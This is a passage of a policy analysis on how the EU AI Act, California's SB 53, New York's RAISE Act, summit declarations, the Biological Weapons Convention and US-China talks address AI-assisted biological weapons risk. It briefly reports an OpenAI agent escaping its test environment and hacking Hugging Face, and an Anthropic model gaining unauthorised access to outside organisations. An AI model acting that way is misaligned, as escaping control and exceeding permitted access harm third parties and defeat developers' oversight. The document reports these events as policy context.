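The duties on providers applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Stan (2026) reported that July, in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff. This is a small team to check every risk in every leading model, and probably only some of its members know much biology.

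The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties to assess and reduce that risk. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) puts the number of recipients at more than 30.

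Publicly known enforcement has mostly concerned cybersecurity and control. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman, asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". In October the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents.

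No comparable case about biological misuse has become public. The requests do cover outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use models, and both would help reveal such misuse.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a critic of the Paris summit who had complained about safety discussions being held in hotels, now chairs the AI Act's scientific panel, and Nicolas Moës is its vice-chair, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Brando Benifei, who spoke at the Paris session on AI and the life sciences, is pressing the AI Office to use its powers more actively. According to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026), he complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from a company blog post.

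### How California defines catastrophic risk

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a model could contribute materially, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage, in one of three ways. The first is by giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon. The others are by committing serious crimes or cyber-attacks without meaningful human oversight, and by escaping the control of its developer or user.

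Help with a weapon is therefore not enough by itself. The possible harm has to be large, and the help has to be expert.

The law also excludes information that anyone can already find in a similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". This makes a legal test of the comparison with web search that the French commission used in 2024 to discount the danger. Because the other source cannot be a foundation model, a developer can cite a textbook to show that its model adds nothing, but not a rival's chatbot.

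The main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. They must:

- publish and follow a framework that covers their thresholds, safeguards, outside testing and protection against theft
- publish a summary of their risk assessments, including the results, when they release a new model
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using models inside the company, usually every three months
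- explain any material change to the framework within 30 days.

They also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how well they follow their framework. This may be the law's most useful provision on biology, because a company that publishes a reassuring summary of worrying test results risks breaking the law. Companies can leave out details to protect public safety or trade secrets, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and why.

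Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law does not require developers to reduce the risks they find. The objection is mostly right. The state can penalise a company for failing to apply the safeguards in its own framework, but the law sets no minimum for those safeguards, so a company could fully follow a weak framework and still release a dangerous model.

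SB 53 and the EU Code will often not cover specialised AI tools for biology, because both apply only to general-purpose models, and SB 53 only to very large ones. California's legislators noted in SB 53 that smaller models might one day need further legislation.

### How New York came to copy California

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025 with its own definition of "critical harm". The threshold was 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The law firm Alston & Bird noted that the definition referred to the "creation or use" of a CBRN weapon.

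New York Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the state's AI safety bill or replace it entirely with California's text. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* describes the compromise she reached with the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores. Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Polk.

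New York's final law uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, including its requirement of expert-level assistance with CBRN weapons, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) shows. That requirement narrowed the weapons clause, but the amendment also lowered the threshold from 100 victims to 50, so less deadly attacks now count. New York kept a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents and higher penalties for repeat offenders.

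| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Chemical and biological weapons | One of four risks that signatories always assess | One of three routes to catastrophic risk | Same wording as California |
| Minimum scale of harm | No fixed figure | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Same as California |
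| Deadline for reporting an incident | 10 days for a death | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, rising to $3 million for repeat violations |

### Federal attempts to override the states

Eight days before Hochul signed the original RAISE Act, President Trump issued an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. It directed the Department of Justice to challenge state laws that conflict with this aim. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the RAISE Act could become a target. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs the courts or Congress to block it.

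Members of Congress produced several competing proposals in 2026. In June, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In return, it would require audits of the leading developers twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, followed in July. Restrepo thought it could become the first comprehensive federal framework for frontier AI (*The FRONTIER Act Explained*, 2026).

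The Senate had two main proposals that autumn. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. On 24 September, the Democratic senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a separate bill. According to Mills, it would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. As of November, Congress had passed no broad AI law.

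If Congress suspended the state laws, the effect on the risk of biological misuse would depend on what replaced them. The Senate draft would let the government stop the release of a dangerous model, which SB 53 does not allow California to do. Suspending the state laws without an equivalent would remove the main American legal duties on developers to assess whether their models could help someone make biological weapons.

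### An example: a model that may help a novice

Suppose a large American company plans to release a model in the EU, California and New York in early 2027. It has signed the EU Code, and all three laws cover the model. Shortly before release, its tests produce uncertain evidence that the model could give a novice meaningful help with a known biological weapon. Anthropic and OpenAI had similarly uncertain evidence about their own models in 2025.

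In the EU, the company cannot use the uncertainty to justify carrying on. Its safety margin has to allow for tests that underestimate the model and safeguards that fail. Outside evaluators need access to a version with the fewest safeguards, and the Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must add protections or restrict access, then assess the model again. Once it judges the risk acceptable, it can release the model without the AI Office's approval. The office receives the Model Report and can investigate afterwards.

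In California, the company must first decide whether it has found a catastrophic risk. A model that gives a novice expert-level guidance is probably covered, but help could be "meaningful" without being "expert-level". If the finding crosses a threshold in the company's framework, the company must do what the framework prescribes, which might mean delaying the release or only adding a filter. It then publishes a summary of its assessment with the model. It does not have to report the finding as a safety incident, because nobody has been hurt.

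From January 2027 the company would have to do much the same in New York. Because the two definitions match, one assessment should largely cover both states.

The differences are larger if someone later uses the model to make a toxin and kills one person. Under the EU Code, the company must report the death within ten days of learning, or having good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. In California it might not have to report the death at all, because the law covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", and a single death is far below the threshold of 50. If the police stop the attacker in time, the EU Code counts the case as a near miss, which can oblige the company to revise its Model Report. Although a foiled plot could be the best warning California gets, the company would not normally have to report it there.

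### Did the laws come out of the summits?

The EU's concern with these weapons predates the Seoul summit. The European Parliament passed the AI Act two months earlier, in March 2024, and recital 110 in the Act's preamble already listed CBRN risks. Samwald and colleagues cite this recital and "international approaches" as the basis for their four risks, but do not mention the Seoul commitments. "International approaches" could include the G7's code of conduct as well as the Bletchley summit.

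The Code was well advanced by the time of the Paris summit. A month later the European Commission published the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which took account of comments on the second draft. The final version included chemical and biological weapons, even though the leaders in Paris had not mentioned them.

California's law had local origins. It followed SB 1047, a stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* traces the new law's emphasis on transparency to an expert report that Newsom had commissioned. Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes that report's finding that evidence of CBRN risks from novices using AI had grown. A California State Assembly analysis attributes the requirement that developers include capability thresholds to the same report. New York then adopted much of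 California's text.

Seoul's influence is easier to see in the form of these laws. The EU and both states require companies to write a framework with thresholds and safeguards, as the Seoul commitments did. The first such frameworks predate Seoul, but the summit made them an international expectation. California's legislators called them "an industry best practice" and made them compulsory because some developers' voluntary reports were not consistent or detailed enough.

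## Later summits, the United Nations and US-China talks

India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. The leaders' text was even vaguer than the one from Paris and again left out chemical and biological weapons, although governments now had more reason to include them. Two months before the summit, the British institute had published test results in which models outscored biologists, and Anthropic and OpenAI had already added safeguards against biological misuse.

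### The New Delhi declaration

The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) covers seven themes, from energy efficiency to skills. Under one of them, "Secure and Trusted AI", the signatories recognise the importance of "security in AI systems" and of "industry-led voluntary measures", and note that it "remains important" to better understand "the potential security aspects". They also recognise the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary collection of tools and tests.

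The declaration does not mention weapons, pathogens or misuse. It also does not use the words "risk" or "safety", both of which appear in the Paris statement. An AFP report carried by Free Malaysia Today (2026) described the declaration as cautious about dangers that included "devastating new pathogens". AFP added the reference to pathogens, and the sentence it quoted in support was about "potential security aspects".

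The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft dated 10 February, has the same security paragraph, word for word, as the final text. India released the final text a day late, on 21 February, to collect more signatures, and the security wording did not change during the delay. Earlier drafts may have gone further on security.

The official list of endorsements has 87 countries, the European Union and a UN agency for agricultural development. New India Samachar's *The world adopted the New Delhi AI Declaration* (2026) later put the total at 91 countries and organisations, so a few probably joined afterwards. Britain, the United States, China and Russia are all on the official list. Of the six countries that had named chemical and biological weapons in Seoul but did not sign in Paris, only Turkey is missing from it.

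The United States signed but still opposed international rules for AI. The day before the release, Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute took the American endorsement as a sign that the agenda was "AI-industry approved". The text supports that reading, since it contains no requests or requirements for AI companies. Stuart Russell, who had accused the drafters in Paris of negligence, called these commitments "not completely inconsequential" and wanted countries to turn them into binding law.

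Britain's decision to sign the Delhi text is harder to explain. In 2025 Downing Street had complained that the Paris statement lacked clarity on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security, and the Delhi text says less about both. Perhaps British officials no longer expected much from summit texts, since their own institute was doing the security work. But Britain made the same choice as the United States at both summits, refusing to sign in Paris and signing in Delhi. Though these are only two cases, they strengthen the suspicion that the US position mattered more in Paris than British ministers admitted.

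### Biology on the Delhi programme

Before the summit, Butchello, who works on biological policy at NTI, wrote that the combination of AI and biology "still isn't getting the attention it needs". He wanted governments and research funders to reward developers who build safeguards into AI tools for biology, and he wanted national rules to focus on the riskiest tools. NTI was also testing a way for design tools to pass information to DNA suppliers. This could help suppliers screen AI-designed sequences, which may not resemble anything on their lists of known dangers.

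Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, raised the subject on the main stage, which no one had done in Paris. He told a packed 7,000-seat hall that there would be "extremely capable biomodels available open-source that could help people create new pathogens". He said the world might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, to coordinate AI, according to The Independent's *Sam Altman warns open-source AI could enable pathogens*.

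Altman's company sells access to closed models, so a warning about open ones suits its business. But the gap he pointed to is real, because the new laws in Europe and California often won't cover specialised biological tools. The comparison with nuclear inspection is weaker, because inspectors can weigh and count uranium, while anyone can copy a downloaded model without leaving a trace.

More detailed discussion took place in smaller meetings, as it had in Paris. The registration form for AISA's *AI Safety and Biosecurity in Asia* (2026) describes a two-hour, closed-door panel on 18 February, billed as part of the official programme. The listed speakers included a retired Indian general, a former US assistant secretary of defence and a policy adviser from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had complained that safety discussions in Paris took place in hotels,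 and this panel's venue was also a hotel, Le Méridien.

Another session was mainly about biology as an industry. DQIndia's *India AI Summit* (2026) reports that scientists and executives discussed how AI could "power the future of biomanufacturing". India had good reason to be interested, since its bioeconomy was worth $165 billion in 2024, according to Butchello.

Anne Bouverot, who had run the Paris summit, gave a keynote on 20 February. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale* (2026), she introduced her last subject by saying "we must speak about safety. Especially for children," and then called for age checks and action against cyberbullying. The risks to children are serious, but they have little in common with what "safety" had meant at Bletchley.

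Fortune (2026) summed up the week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The Paris signatories had supported a scientific panel on AI at the United Nations. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025, along with a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments and others, and limited both to non-military uses of AI. By the time of the Delhi summit, the Assembly had confirmed the panel's 40 members, and the secretary-general, António Guterres, said the panel would begin work towards "science-led governance".

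This limit, like the footnote about civil AI in the Paris statement, does not exclude the misuse of a public chatbot, so the panel could study biological misuse within its mandate.

### Trump's plan to verify a treaty with AI

The Biological Weapons Convention, the UN's main forum for biological weapons, has banned them since 1975. But it still has no formal way to verify that states comply, as Lentzos (2025) pointed out in *Statement on Biological Weapons*. The United States rejected a draft agreement on verification in 2001 and remained reluctant afterwards.

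On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He spent less than two minutes of the 58-minute speech on the subject, according to *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a post on The Trench, a blog about biological and chemical disarmament.

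Trump was proposing to use AI to reduce the weapons risk, whereas ministers in Seoul had worried that AI could increase it. A system that compared governments' declarations with research papers and trade records might help expose a secret laboratory, but it would not stop a chatbot from helping a terrorist. Trump added that AI "also can be dangerous", but The Trench doubted that he had the convention in mind at that point, because he was improvising.

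A month later, in a statement to the General Assembly's disarmament committee, the United States (2025) expressed concern that "some countries and non-state actors are pursuing biological weapons". It invited other countries to help develop "trustworthy 21st century tools", especially AI, to enforce the convention. The statement brought non-state actors, biological weapons and AI back together in an official diplomatic text, but it did not address what an attacker might learn from AI models. It also discussed chemical weapons at length, with accusations against Iran, Sudan and Russia, but suggested no role for AI there.

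Some experts welcomed the idea cautiously. Fluegel (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, called the announcement "unexpected". The Trench lists him among several authors who outlined how AI might help.

American officials gave more detail in Geneva on 15 December 2025. The convention's members were supposed to meet for three days, but Russia objected to the agenda and the meeting closed the same afternoon, as CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) recounts. At lunchtime the US delegation held a side event. Its flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), promised to answer the question "What exactly is AI?" Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested several uses for the technology:

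- helping governments to complete the reports they exchange about their biological activities
- flagging research that might be a cause for concern
- monitoring supply chains, detecting an attack early and tracing who was responsible
- improving the screening of DNA orders.

DiNanno was cautious about AI's role in verification, saying that it could "possibly support eventual verification measures". He did not mention AI when he returned to verification in his final paragraph.

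The United States did not submit a working paper on the plan at the December meetings. According to The Trench, the officials also sidestepped a question about how to ensure that such a system worked and maintain confidence in it. An AI system for detecting cheating is of little use if an accused government can dismiss it as an American product. Russia would not even accept the agenda of a meeting, so it seems unlikely to accept the findings of an American model.

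CBW Events was less critical of the side event and said DiNanno's presence showed that the proposal had political attention. The Trench's writer, who had attended the convention's meetings for 29 years, could recall only three earlier visits by an American official of that rank or higher. In its first three months, the proposal had high-level support but no published plan.

### The negotiations in Geneva in 2026

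Members of the convention were already working on ways to strengthen it before Trump's speech. According to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025), a working group failed to finish its report in December 2025. The group scheduled three more sessions for 2026.

One of its main proposals is a permanent mechanism for reviewing science and technology, which could give the convention a regular way to assess what AI adds to the danger, in place of occasional speeches. At the August session, delegates made progress on how often the mechanism would report to governments, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). They remained divided over trade. Some countries wanted easier access to biological materials and technology for peaceful work, while others insisted on their right to block transfers that might help a weapons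 programme.

Experts around the negotiations also discussed AI. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026), a piece for the UN's disarmament research institute, lists AI-enabled risks among the threats that measures to strengthen the convention must cover.

The last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026. In a video address, Guterres told delegates that new tools, including AI, were making the destructive side of biology "more accessible, and faster to unleash than ever before". He urged them to agree on the report that week so it could go to the convention's review conference in 2027 (Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*).

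The concern at Bletchley and Seoul was essentially that AI could make these weapons "more accessible", and the head of the United Nations was now raising it with the diplomats responsible for biological weapons. In that sense the concern had returned to diplomacy, but with less force, because the session needed consensus and a review mechanism would only produce assessments. AI companies would have no new duties. Chemical weapons fall under a separate treaty, so success in Geneva would not cover them.

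### What Trump and Xi discussed

Any limit on the most capable models would need both the United States and China, which develop most of them. The two governments held a dialogue on AI shortly before President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026 (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Trump and Xi then agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, and the White House announced that they would call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

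NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, published on the day of the White House meeting, urged the presidents to start work on AI and biological weapons. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in the Chinese government's account of the talks, Xi told Trump that the two sides could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI. The British hosts at Bletchley had used "misuse" as their heading for biological attacks, but the word also covers fraud, hacking and much else, so the phrase alone does not show that the two leaders discussed weapons of mass destruction.

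Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave the most specific account of what this meant. He told CNBC that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision made with advanced AI, and did not want AI to carry out major military actions by itself (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). Neither government explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

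Bessent was describing how armed forces should use AI. The Seoul paragraph was about people outside government who get help from a commercial model, and military rules do not affect them. The safety channel might be more useful. If one government discovered that somebody was using a model to plan a biological attack, it could use the channel to warn the other, provided that officials interpret "safety" broadly enough.

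In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, a commentary for the Center for European Policy Analysis, Lewis (2026) considers an international agreement on AI and these weapons unrealistic. Lewis argues that the major powers would first have to see the threat the same way and agree that it needs action, and that neither China nor Russia seemed willing to discuss AI's risks seriously. Lewis would not begin negotiations at the United Nations, because every additional participant makes agreement harder. China would have to take part, but might negotiate mainly to slow the United States down. Lewis adds that effective controls could easily become too restrictive, because the same equipment can brew beer or grow a pathogen.

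One of these points was out of date within a month, when Washington and Beijing held their dialogue. Lewis was right that talking is much easier than reaching a formal agreement. The commentary is least convincing where it plays down the threat. Lewis argues that biological weapons are easy to make but so hard to control that almost nobody has used them, and that AI does not change this. That overlooks Japan's use of plague in China during the Second World War and the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. The fear of infecting one's own side also restrains an army more than it does a terrorist who expects to die.

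### Two ideas for separating the subjects

After Paris, two commentaries published by the think tank RUSI proposed separating severe risks from the rest of the summit agenda. One of them, *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* by Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, called for two-track summits with a separate track for frontier AI, an idea it credited to an Oxford report. If that wasn't possible, it proposed a new forum.

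India organised the summit around seven themes instead of the two tracks, and the declaration changed even "Safe & Trusted AI" to "Secure and Trusted AI". Campos and Touzet had also thought Britain's refusal to sign in Paris might mean that it would defend the legacy of Bletchley. Britain signed in Delhi, which makes that less likely.

As a fallback, they hoped that technical experts from rival countries would begin with peaceful uses of AI and move on to its dangers. That has not happened either, at least not in the form they had in mind. The UN panel brings scientists together, but it covers AI as a whole. The US-China dialogue deals more directly with the dangers, but it is between two governments, and its results so far have come from political leaders.

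Ó hÉigeartaigh's proposal has fared better. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, he proposed a separate, narrower process for security risks, which British and American experts would start. Allied countries could join later through the network of AI safety institutes, and a country on good terms with both China and the West, such as Singapore, could help bring in China. He also said a serious incident might make governments more willing to cooperate.

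Several things have happened roughly as he expected. The Trump administration rejected global governance in Delhi but agreed to a narrow channel with China seven months later. The agreement followed a summer in which AI agents had broken into outside computer systems, though there is no proof that those incidents caused it. The two presidents dealt with each other directly, so they did not need an intermediary such as Singapore.

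The United States signed the very broad Delhi declaration, so his argument that a narrow focus would win American support more easily than a broad one needs correcting. It evidently does not mind a wide range of subjects when signatories are asked for nothing. Participants in a narrow process would have to ask for something, such as shared test results or an agreed threshold, and no government has yet publicly made such a request on biology to Washington and Beijing together.

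Separation also has a drawback that neither commentary fully addresses. The US-China talks include only two countries, whereas the summits are one of the few places where countries without frontier developers can ask what the developers are doing about biological misuse.

The next AI summit will take place in Geneva in 2027, the same year as the review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention's diplomats already meet there, so the organisers could invite them at little expense. Campos and Touzet's frontier track would be an obvious place for them.
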